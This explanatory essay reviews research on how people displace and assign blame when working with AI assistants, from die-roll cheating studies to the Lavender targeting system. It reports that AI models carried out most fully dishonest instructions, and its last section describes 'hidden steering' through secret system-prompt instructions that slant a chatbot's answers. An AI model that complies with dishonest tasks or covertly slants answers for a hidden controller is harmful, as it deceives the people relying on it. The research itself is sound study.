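Even when a question in office work has a correct answer, the person who answered it often never learns whether they got it right. A Nevada referee may hear that a ruling was wrong only if the losing side challenges it, and many people who lose will not. Even if they do, the court leaves questions of fact to the referee, so a factual error from the assistant's summary may never be discovered. The referee can easily check dates and sums, but an assistant's good record on those is little evidence that it has described a witness's testimony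 fairly.

Even with prompt and complete feedback, small differences between good assistants take a long time to detect. An assistant that is right 90% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of making seven or fewer errors in 100 rulings, and with that record it could easily pass for one that is right 95% of the time. Rare interference is also easy to miss. If a controller slants one ruling in a hundred, a random check of 100 rulings has about a 37% chance of including no slanted ones. Any that the check does find may look like ordinary mistakes.

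## How operators hand responsibility to the machine

An operator who seldom learns whether a ruling was right still has to decide how carefully to check each case. How carefully they check probably depends on whether they see the ruling as their own. *Displaced responsibility* means treating a choice as the machine's and therefore feeling less answerable for it. A referee who signs a wrong draft and thinks "the system denied that claim" has displaced responsibility, although Nevada leaves the decision entirely to the referee.

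The idea of displaced responsibility comes from research on moral disengagement, which is how people do things they would normally condemn without condemning themselves. In *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura (2002) argued that moral standards restrain people most when they admit they are contributing to harm. People can avoid admitting this if they see their actions as an authority's orders. Bandura's examples include Nazi prison staff who said they had only carried out orders, and Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which Milgram ordered participants to punish someone and told them he took full responsibility.

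An AI assistant cannot take responsibility for anything, and the operator can usually overrule it. Any authority it has comes from its reputation for being right or from the organisation that installed it, but that may be enough for operators to treat it as responsible. Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that military decision-support systems could weaken their users' sense of moral agency and so erode accountability.

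People can displace responsibility onto a subordinate as well as a superior, and a machine can fill either role. Bandura observed that superiors who want something discreditable done rarely order it openly. They hint, avoid asking questions whose answers would incriminate them, and later blame an overzealous subordinate. An operator who gives an assistant a vague goal and doesn't look at how it meets that goal is in the superior's position.

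People who displace responsibility can still be diligent. Bandura distinguished a sense of duty to one's superiors from a sense of accountability for the effects of one's actions, and noted that a person can have a strong sense of duty without feeling accountable at all. A referee might meet every deadline and follow every procedure for using the assistant, yet feel nothing about a worker who wrongly loses benefits. If asked, that referee would probably say, sincerely, that they feel responsible for their work.

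*Diffusion of responsibility* means that each person feels less responsible when many people share a task. Google's engineers might assume that the agency tests the tool, the agency's managers might assume that referees catch its errors, and the referees might assume that somebody tested it. They would all feel less responsible, even if none of them thought the machine had made the decision.

A *responsibility gap* exists when nobody is properly answerable. Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, trace the term to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who was concerned with autonomous machines whose behaviour their makers and users can neither control nor predict. Unlike displacement and diffusion, which concern what people feel, a gap concerns who actually deserves blame. A referee who could have opened the file but didn't is answerable, even if they feel little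 responsibility. If an employer planted the error where no reasonable check would find it, the referee may be blameless, but there is still no gap because the employer is to blame.

### Delegating, following advice and approving

An operator who delegates a choice lets the machine make it, perhaps without ever learning what it chose. One who follows advice hears the machine's recommendation and then makes the choice. One who approves a proposal receives a finished decision that takes effect if they accept it.

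The Nevada referee may delegate, take advice and approve in a single case, by letting the assistant pick out the relevant documents, asking which outcome it favors, and signing its draft. Although approval leaves the human as much in charge on paper as advice does, in practice it may be closer to delegation, because an operator can approve a proposal without forming their own view.

Researchers have mostly studied these acts separately, and their results differ enough that a finding about one is a poor guide to the others.

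### Vague instructions and cheating

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls that only they could see. Each report paid from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6, so participants could earn more by lying. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them. Some of those using the machine wrote rules for what it should report for each number. Others trained it by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or always 6. A last group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

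| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine an explicit rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | about 15% |

A second study gave its 801 participants the option of reporting the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

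Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Somebody who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out what that involves, without spelling out the lie as they would have to in a rule such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". Bandura found the same kind of displacement among superiors who prefer to hint at what they want.

Honesty also fell steeply when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls, so the fall is not just a result of comparing dial settings with written reports. But displaced responsibility may not fully explain it. Participants who wrote explicit rules had to spell out their lies, yet they were still about 20 points less honest than those who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Participants may also have taken a dial marked "maximize profit" as a sign that the people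 who built it think maximising profit is acceptable. And when participants could choose whether to delegate, they were no keener to do so with the vaguer methods, so they don't seem to have been seeking moral cover. Köbis and colleagues also asked about participants' moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so the experiments don't show that people felt less responsible when they gave vague instructions.

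The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI. By participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, a share similar to that under explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. In a similar experiment on tax, participants earned money, then had an agent declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%, a small but reliable difference. People's honesty depended far more on how vaguely they could express a request than on whether a machine received it.

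Human and AI agents differed more in how they responded. When the instructions called for full cheating, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of them, even though refusing cost them money. Four AI models released in 2023 and 2024 complied with about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. A colleague may therefore refuse a dishonest task that most of these models would carry out.

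Vague instructions are easier to disown, perhaps partly because instructing a computer does not feel much like acting. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, measured this feeling through people's sense of time. People usually perceive the delay between their own deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it is. In two experiments, participants gave a computer a command, the computer acted on it, and an outcome followed. By this measure, participants felt they had caused the computer's action but not the final outcome.

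When the researchers asked directly, participants did judge that they had caused the outcome if their command was specific and the outcome was meaningful. The tasks were harmless, so the experiments are weak evidence about guilt. But the results are consistent with the die-roll studies, where people cheated less when they had to say exactly what they wanted. Didion and colleagues conclude that designers cannot rely on users to feel responsible intuitively, and should instead prompt them to reflect on what they have done.

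### Handing over a moral choice

In the die-roll experiments, people gained money from the machine's dishonesty. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) removed that incentive in two experiments with 5,639 people. By default, a $5 donation would buy a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria. Participants could actively switch to a $7 donation that would buy vitamin A for seven children. The researchers carried out the decisions of one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to an AI or to another participant, depending on their group. Those who did would never learn which charity got the money.

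Most of Hüholt and Szech's participants kept a moral decision for themselves, but they were more willing to give it to an AI than to a stranger. In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, which used representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. Earlier research, by contrast, had found that people object to machines making moral decisions.

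Participants had no reason to think that the stranger, another randomly chosen participant, knew more about charities than they did. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people would prefer an AI to someone more knowledgeable, such as a doctor who had worked with malaria patients.

Avoiding responsibility was only part of why people delegated to the AI. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to a person (about 12 people) said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19% of those who delegated to the AI (about 13 people). About 30 people said the AI would make a better decision, while only one said so of the human. Judging by these answers, nearly all the extra delegation to the AI came from people who thought it would choose well or who gave some other reason. However, people may be more willing to say that the AI knows better than to admit that they wanted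 to avoid responsibility.

The second experiment tested the role of responsibility by making the donation real for some participants and hypothetical for others. A real donation raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% but lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. A wish to escape a burdensome choice cannot alone explain this result, because it should have increased both kinds of delegation. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people feel a duty to decide when the alternative is another human, but see an AI as a different way of deciding.

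Participants who delegated also rated their responsibility lower, by 0.76 points on a five-point scale and by a further 0.24 if they had delegated to the AI. Handing the choice to a machine may make people feel less responsible, or people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate. Hüholt and Szech acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two explanations.

### Following advice and keeping the blame

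The evidence that people displace responsibility is weaker when a machine only advises them. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues asked 1,817 people to report a single die roll, for pay that rose with the number reported, from £0.50 to £3. Some first read advice to report honestly or to lie, written either by a person or by GPT-J, a language model much weaker than current ones. Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. The average was 3.98 without advice, 4.00 with AI advice to be honest, and 4.59 with AI advice to lie. Human advice to lie had the same effect (4.58), and telling people whether a person or an AI had written the advice made no difference.

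Participants also rated who was responsible for their report, from 0 (entirely themselves) to 100 (entirely the adviser). Among those who knew whether the advice came from an AI or a human, the average was 28 for the AI and 27 for the human, so they kept most of the responsibility in both cases. Participants who thought lying was more justifiable or more common reported higher rolls, but giving the adviser more responsibility did not predict higher rolls once the analysis accounted for their other beliefs. The advice therefore seems to have worked by making lying look normal rather than by giving participants someone to blame. Participants answered these questions after reporting their rolls, so some answers may be excuses made up afterwards.

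Some people insist that a decision was their own even after an AI has influenced it. In interviews for *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decision-making, participants who had read an AI's reasoning described it as a guide towards the "correct" answer but did not feel they had given up control. One said the AI had confirmed they were going in the right direction, and that "the authorship was mine". An assistant can therefore change an operator's decision while the operator still feels fully responsible for it. A few interviews cannot show how common this is, but a controller might well prefer an operator who will defend a slanted conclusion as their own.

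People may be more inclined to share blame with a machine when their own reputation is at stake. Dong and Bocian tested this in three studies with 1,259 people, who read about imaginary misdeeds. In one, participants imagined that either they or someone called Riley had $10 to divide with a stranger and kept $8. Before the decision, an AI adviser had called this split either ethical or unethical. Participants then judged the conduct on a scale from −50 to 50:

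| | They kept the $8 | Riley kept the $8 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI had called the split ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| The AI had called the split unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

People judged themselves more leniently than they judged Riley with the AI's approval, but more harshly without it. Dong and Bocian conclude that people transfer responsibility to AI for their own wrongs but not for other people's. However, shifting blame to the AI cannot explain why its approval also made participants harsher towards Riley, by slightly more than it made them lenient towards themselves. The researchers also did not ask directly how responsible the AI was. In another study, about a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, they used how capable of perceiving and thinking the car seemed as a stand-in for responsibility. Participants rated the car at 3.9 out of 7 when they imagined owning it and 3.5 when they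 imagined someone else did.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite. The researchers asked people to imagine processing bank loans with either an AI or a human colleague, and then learning that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. It was unclear who had caused the problem. In the first of four studies, with 302 people, participants rated their own responsibility at 47.8 out of 100 when their partner was an AI and 40.8 when it was human. Two later studies found gaps of about 10 points. The researchers attribute the difference to people seeing an AI as carrying out its instructions within fixed limits, which leaves the human as the one who could have done otherwise.

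The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, while Dong and Bocian compared people's judgments of themselves with their judgments of others. A loan officer could blame an AI less than they would blame a colleague, and still blame it more for their own mistake than for someone else's.

Nyilasy and colleagues' last study varied both whether the team included an AI and whether participants judged themselves or another person. Its averages suggest that an AI is not an especially good scapegoat. People on a team with an AI gave themselves 8.5 points less responsibility than they gave another person in the same position, while on all-human teams the difference was 9.8 points. But all these judgments were about imaginary wrongdoing, and admitting fault in a questionnaire has no consequences.

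### When approval is the only option

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied people who oversee a machine and have to accept or reject what it offers. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that faced ten emergencies. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI had greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

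Participants with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also decided faster, and they made better decisions because the AI always left the right action available in the first nine emergencies. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with four or six, and narrowing six options to two made no detectable difference to accuracy.

It is unclear whether the single-option group shifted responsibility to the machine. According to the abstract, participants' judgments of the AI's responsibility did not change. However, the results section reports a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups, without giving its direction. Participants with one option may simply have recognised that they had little control. They also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the crash, and they were arguably right about the second point.

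Having more options made participants feel more responsible for the last crash, even though they could not have prevented it. Their sense of responsibility depended on how much choice they seemed to have, not on whether any option would have worked. An organisation could therefore make its overseers feel responsible by adding an option that nobody would sensibly pick. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and argue that oversight based on them should not satisfy legal requirements.

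A referee who can only accept or reject a draft is like the single-option group, while one who can rewrite it has many options. But rewriting takes time, so for a referee with only a few minutes, accepting may be the only realistic option, even though the software offers others.

### From feeling less answerable to checking less

Displaced responsibility affects beliefs if operators who feel less answerable also look at less evidence. There is a simple reason to expect this. If checking a draft is worthwhile only when it prevents an error that the operator would feel responsible for, then:

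value of a check = *r* × *e* × *c* × *L*

Here *r* is the share of responsibility the operator feels, *e* is how often they think the assistant is wrong, *c* is the share of errors a check would catch, and *L* is how much time they would give to avoid being fully responsible for one wrong ruling. Suppose a referee thinks 15% of drafts are wrong, expects to catch 40% of the errors, and would give three hours to avoid being fully responsible for a wrong ruling. A check is then worth 10.8 minutes to a referee who feels fully responsible, and 5.4 minutes to one who feels half responsible. If a proper check takes 10 minutes, only the first referee will do it, so a partial loss of responsibility can end checking altogether.

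The formula assumes that people weigh benefits against drawbacks, which busy operators may not do. Experiments support it, but the evidence is uneven. In Skitka's study of students with an automated flight aid, participants who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for events the aid failed to announce and 0.66 for wrong instructions. These correlations are strong but come from 39 students who answered after the flights, and some may have been excusing a poor performance. Students who believed that the aid made them more accurate also made more errors, so the effect of displaced responsibility is hard to separate from the effect of trust.

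Skitka, Mosier and Burdick provide better evidence in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), an experiment that varied accountability, again using simulated flights. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who were not accountable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* found something similar in a smaller experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the better one only when they were not held accountable.

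Professionals responded differently. Mosier and colleagues found that making airline pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, whether or not the experimenters had made them accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, likewise found that students and pilots who felt accountable verified the automation more often. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instructions may add little to how accountable they feel. But the correlation may arise because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more, in which case making pilots feel more accountable would not necessarily lead them to check more.

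There is fairly good evidence that students working with simple aids check more when they are held accountable. None of these experiments used a language model. The argument about displaced responsibility also needs an experiment that first leads people to see a decision as the machine's and then measures how much evidence they examine, and none of these did that.

### From wanting to hand over a choice to trusting the machine

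Wanting to give up a choice may also lead people to persuade themselves that the machine is good at making it. Hüholt and Szech tested this by asking all participants in their second experiment how capable AI was of making such decisions. When participants could delegate to an AI, their average rating was 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. When they could delegate only to a person, the average was 2.47 either way.

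Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-serving belief. In their view, a real donation creates a burden that people can escape by delegating to the AI, and a higher opinion of the AI makes delegating respectable. People who already admired AI were more likely to delegate to it, but that cannot explain the difference between groups, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and compared whole groups, including everyone who decided for themselves.

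The effect is small, at 0.17 SD, and even the highest average rating was below the midpoint of the scale. But if only the roughly 30% who delegated raised their opinion, they would have raised it by about 0.6 points each. A more serious problem is that participants may have had an honest reason to think better of the AI. If they learned that researchers would let an AI direct real money to a charity, they could reasonably infer that it works. They could not infer this about a hypothetical AI or a human delegate. Inferring that the AI works would produce the same ratings without any self-deception.

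Any such inference would have been too generous, because the researchers had trained the AI on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it was imitating the sort of people who were consulting it. They had not told participants how it worked. Hüholt and Szech argue that this kind of ignorance makes self-serving belief possible, because nothing contradicts a flattering guess. An experiment could test their explanation by keeping the AI equally real for everyone and varying only how unpleasant the choice was. Telling everyone how accurate the AI was would be a weaker test, because the difference between real and hypothetical donations should shrink whether people had been deceiving themselves or guessing honestly.

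If people do raise their opinion of a machine to justify relying on it, this would compound the effect of feeling less responsible. The referee who feels half responsible thinks a check is worth 5.4 minutes. If that referee also comes to believe that only 7.5% of drafts are wrong, instead of 15%, the value falls to 2.7 minutes. The referee would then check less and find fewer errors, which would seem to confirm the new opinion. Nobody has yet followed operators long enough to see whether this happens.

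### Lavender

The most serious allegations of displaced responsibility concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military used during the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. They said the army then told officers to treat the system's choices much like an order and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence.

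One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target and added only a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man. Another said they trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and called such systems "merely tools for analysts". It added that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

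The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their accounts against the army's records. But the military's reply about its rules does not establish what officers did, since an army can require an independent examination and still allow only 20 seconds for it. If the accounts are accurate, the officers deferred to the computer partly because their superiors had told them to accept its output. This is close to the obedience that Bandura described, and the superiors could in turn justify the order by citing the 90% figure.

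The remark about coldness combines displaced responsibility with perceived neutrality. A system without anger can still pick the wrong person, though the officer had a point, because a grieving soldier may well judge badly and revenge plays no part in a machine's output. If one in ten of the 37,000 people on the list had no link to Hamas, it contained about 3,700 such people, and confirming that a target was male would not have identified them.

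## Whom others blame when a person follows a machine

An operator may feel that the machine made a decision, but other people may not accept that as an excuse. If a referee signs a wrong draft ruling and the worker complains, managers, judges and reporters will decide for themselves who was at fault. They might be more lenient towards the referee if they hear that the system recommended the ruling, or they might blame the referee even for errors that Google or the agency should have prevented.

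### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. The term compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Operators had to infer the water level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. A clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to stop the reactor. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming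 the accident primarily on "human error".

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. The car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. But video showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash, and the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later charged the driver with negligent homicide, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which argues that keeping a "human in the loop" can shift liability from a system's provider to its users.

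The way officials certify a machine can also make its operator seem like the only one who failed. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. The two junior pilots, who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, mishandled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. By the certification standard, the autopilot had worked correctly. Similarly, Nevada's assistant could draft a wrong ruling and still meet the accuracy requirement in Google's contract, but the referee who signed the ruling would have no such defence.

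People sometimes blame the machine instead of its operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, because the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators seem most likely to be blamed when an accident makes news immediately and they had even a small chance to prevent it.

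Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often people are blamed this way. In three of them, the operators also made real mistakes. Blaming them was unfair only to the extent that it exceeded their share of control or let others escape blame. The British subpostmasters who went to prison over Horizon's false figures are a clearer example of unfair blame, because many had done nothing wrong.

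### Using the machine as a scapegoat

Other writers expect people to blame the machine instead of the human. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, recall that when Lufthansa's main domestic competitor went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's fares rose sharply and the airline blamed its automated booking system. The excuse did not calm the public, and the head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

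Feier and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can avoid punishment by delegating a task to a machine. They had 149 people at a German university solve ten logic puzzles and then choose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. The agent was a third participant in one group and an algorithm in the other. The researchers designed the algorithm to make as many errors as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4, and set the amount for each possible outcome in advance.

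| | Average reward after failure | Average reward after success |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm group: used own answers | €0.85 | €2.38 |
| Algorithm group: delegated to the algorithm | €1.30 | €2.70 |
| Human group: used own answers | €0.73 | €2.03 |
| Human group: delegated to a person | €0.83 | €2.09 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the algorithm received 44 cents more than those who had relied on themselves, a statistically significant difference. Delegating to a person made no significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

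The evidence for this is weak. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. Based on a calculation from the reported figures, a gap this large between the groups would arise by chance about one time in five even if the kind of agent made no difference. People who delegated to the algorithm also received 32 cents more after a success. That difference was not significant either, but it suggests that participants may simply have approved of using the algorithm, whatever the result.

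People may blame an AI heavily if it chooses a harmful method by itself. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They judged the AI more severely than the user. A vague instruction makes cheating easier for the person who gives it, and this result suggests that it may also make them look less guilty. However, the experiment had no version with a human agent, and people might be just as lenient towards someone whose human assistant stole the money.

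### Following a machine's advice

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a summary of research from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes scenarios about courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare in which someone made a decision that suggested racial bias. Participants held that person less responsible if an AI adviser had contributed to the decision, and a human adviser reduced responsibility by about the same amount. Participants expected algorithms to be less accurate in such matters, so an adviser apparently does not have to seem reliable to provide an excuse.

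*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) measured what people would pay to punish real conduct, rather than their opinions about imaginary cases. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset programme. Some first read advice to be selfish or to share, written by either a person or GPT-4. The researchers then gave 633 American evaluators 70 points each, of which they could spend up to 20 on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. The evaluators knew who had written the advice and which option it favoured, but did not read it.

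| Selfish choice made after | Human advice | AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to be selfish | 4.35 points spent on punishment | 4.33 |
| Advice to share | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishment when the decision-maker had chosen selfishly without any advice. Following selfish advice therefore reduced punishment by about a fifth. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a gap of more than about a third of a point.

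Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, on a scale from 0 (entirely the decision-maker's) to 100 (entirely the adviser's). When decision-makers had followed selfish advice, human advisers received an average of 37.8 and the AI 35.7. Leib and colleagues had expected people to blame a human adviser more than an AI and therefore to punish the decision-maker less. Evaluators did blame the human adviser slightly more, but they did not punish the decision-maker less. A two-point difference may be too small to affect what people will pay to punish someone. Evaluators may also have thought less about the adviser when deciding on punishment, because they were punishing only the decision-maker.

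### Sharing a task with a machine

Nyilasy and colleagues' studies of bank teams seem to point the other way, because people held a human more responsible when the teammate was an AI. In one study, 602 people judged an employee whose team had either falsified clients' financial information or misnumbered some files. They rated the employee's responsibility about 12 points higher out of 100 when the teammate was an AI. The seriousness of the harm made no significant difference.

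Participants also thought the employee had more autonomy when working with an AI. In a statistical analysis, this belief accounted for 5.3 of the 12 points. This supports the researchers' explanation, but participants rated responsibility and autonomy one after the other on similar sliders, so the two answers may have influenced each other.

The sliders also divided a fixed total between the two teammates, so participants who blamed an AI less than they would a human colleague had to blame the employee more, even if they thought no worse of the employee. The studies therefore show that people give an AI a smaller share of the blame than they would a human colleague, but not that people are angrier at an employee who works with an AI or would punish that employee more.

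### When the machine cannot be liable

An AI system cannot be a defendant or pay compensation in an American court, so jurors have to assign any fault they see in it to a person or company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each and divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the person who used it and the AI itself. The jurors then learned that the AI could not legally bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

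Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one. They did so more often when the company had contributed to the harm. In one case, an editor used an AI system to work on an author's manuscript, which then leaked. Three jurors began with the same division of fault but revised it differently:

| | Author | Company | Editor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
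| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror's revision | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another juror's revision | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third juror's revision | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One juror moved all the AI's fault to the company. Another raised everybody's share in proportion. The third blamed the author and editor more and the company less. If the author had lost $100,000 and the law deducted the author's share of the fault, the author would receive $90,000, $88,000 and $75,000 respectively. Some American states deny compensation to a victim who bears even 1% of the fault, and there the author would receive nothing under any of the three verdicts.

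Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean the shift of the AI's share of fault to the victim or the user instead of the company. Leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%). But that count includes jurors who only scaled up the other parties' existing shares, which is a reasonable way to deal with a missing party. In 26 verdicts, or 27% of those the researchers could assess this way, the victim's or user's share rose by more than scaling up would explain. These were about 7% of all verdicts in the experiment.

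Some of these changes may also have occurred because jurors had second thoughts. No group divided the fault twice with the AI still included, so the experiment cannot show how much jurors would have changed their minds anyway. Still, neither a company that deploys an AI system nor the operator can count on escaping blame. By the looser count, the user's share rose in about half of the verdicts that had blamed the AI.

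### Why the findings differ

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they compare the AI with people in different roles. Outside observers in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies gave an AI teammate about 35% of the responsibility and a human teammate 45% to 49%. Leib and colleagues' evaluators gave an AI adviser about 36% and a human adviser about 38%. The AI's share was nearly the same in both roles, while a human received more as an equal partner than as an adviser. The similarity between the AI's shares may be partly a coincidence, since one set of studies was about bank errors and the other about selfishness. But this pattern would explain how an AI can be as good an excuse as a human adviser and a worse one than a human colleague.

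Delegation may differ from both, because someone who hands over a task entirely did not choose the harmful act, while someone who follows advice did. Feier and colleagues' results and the bank-hacking scenario are consistent with milder judgments of people who delegate, but neither is strong evidence. Testing this would require an experiment that gives an AI and a human the same task, varies whether they advise or decide, and asks the same participants about both responsibility and punishment.

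Most of these experiments also leave out the designers, managers and regulators whom Elish's moral crumple zone protects. Participants who divided responsibility between a bank employee and an AI could not blame the bank or the software company. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors could blame a company, and their responses modestly support Elish. Some of them shifted fault from the AI to its user, though more often than not they did so in proportion to the shares they had already assigned.

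### Feeling excused and being held to account

An operator can therefore feel excused and still be held accountable. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, people who followed selfish advice still received about four-fifths of the punishment given to those who had no advice. Outside the lab, a judge recommended a $15,000 fine for an attorney who relied on AI tools and filed documents containing false information in October 2024. Leib and colleagues report that courts have issued fines of $1,000 to $15,000 in similar cases.

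Operators and onlookers may also judge the operator's freedom by different evidence. A Nevada referee with a few minutes to check a long draft may feel that the system has already decided the case, while someone reviewing the ruling later will see that the referee had full authority to change it. If people assign blame by how free a person seemed, the rule that leaves the decision to the referee will make others blame the referee more, even if the referee had too little time to check the draft properly.

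Overriding the assistant can be riskier still. In the punishment experiment, evaluators spent an average of 4.34 points punishing people who had followed selfish advice and 6.12 punishing those who had acted selfishly against advice to share. Suppose a referee receives 4.34 units of blame for a wrong ruling that follows the assistant, 6.12 for one that overrides it, and none for a correct ruling. To minimize blame, the referee would override a draft only when its chance of being wrong exceeded 6.12/(6.12 + 4.34), or about 59%, rather than the 50% threshold that would minimize errors. People may not judge honest mistakes as they judge selfishness, so the exact figure means little. But if overriding a machine attracts more blame than following it, a referee who wants to avoid blame will sign some drafts that they believe are probably wrong.

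## Slanted assistants in ordinary use

A referee who signs doubtful drafts to avoid blame will also pass on any slant added to them. *Hidden steering* means slanting an assistant's answers towards a controller's goal without telling the operator. It takes little technical skill, because an assistant usually works from a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the user does not see, and a controller can add a few sentences to it.

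Most persuasion experiments described so far used an assistant that openly took a side. Operators have less reason to resist an unannounced slant, so hidden steering might work better than open argument. But a controller who wants to stay hidden has to hold back, which might make the steering less effective.

### A few minutes with a partisan chatbot

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, a chatbot to help with two tasks. Without telling participants, they randomly assigned each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version. All three ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, and the researchers made the partisan versions by adding a hidden instruction to whatever the participant typed. The partisan versions were strongly slanted. On a political questionnaire, the conservative version declined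 to take a position on 6% of the questions and the liberal version on none, compared with 76% for the neutral version.

In the first task, participants rated their support for two obscure policies, one that conservatives tend to favour (such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end in divorce) and one that liberals tend to favour (such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law). They then asked the chatbot about both policies and rated their support again. Compared with people who used the neutral version, Democrats who used the conservative version became more supportive of the conservative policy, and Republicans who used the liberal version became less supportive of it. The conservative version also reduced support for the liberal policy in both parties.

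The neutral version already raised support for the liberal policy, so the liberal version raised it no further. An assistant can evidently move opinion even when nobody has deliberately slanted it, and the experiment measured only what the slant added.

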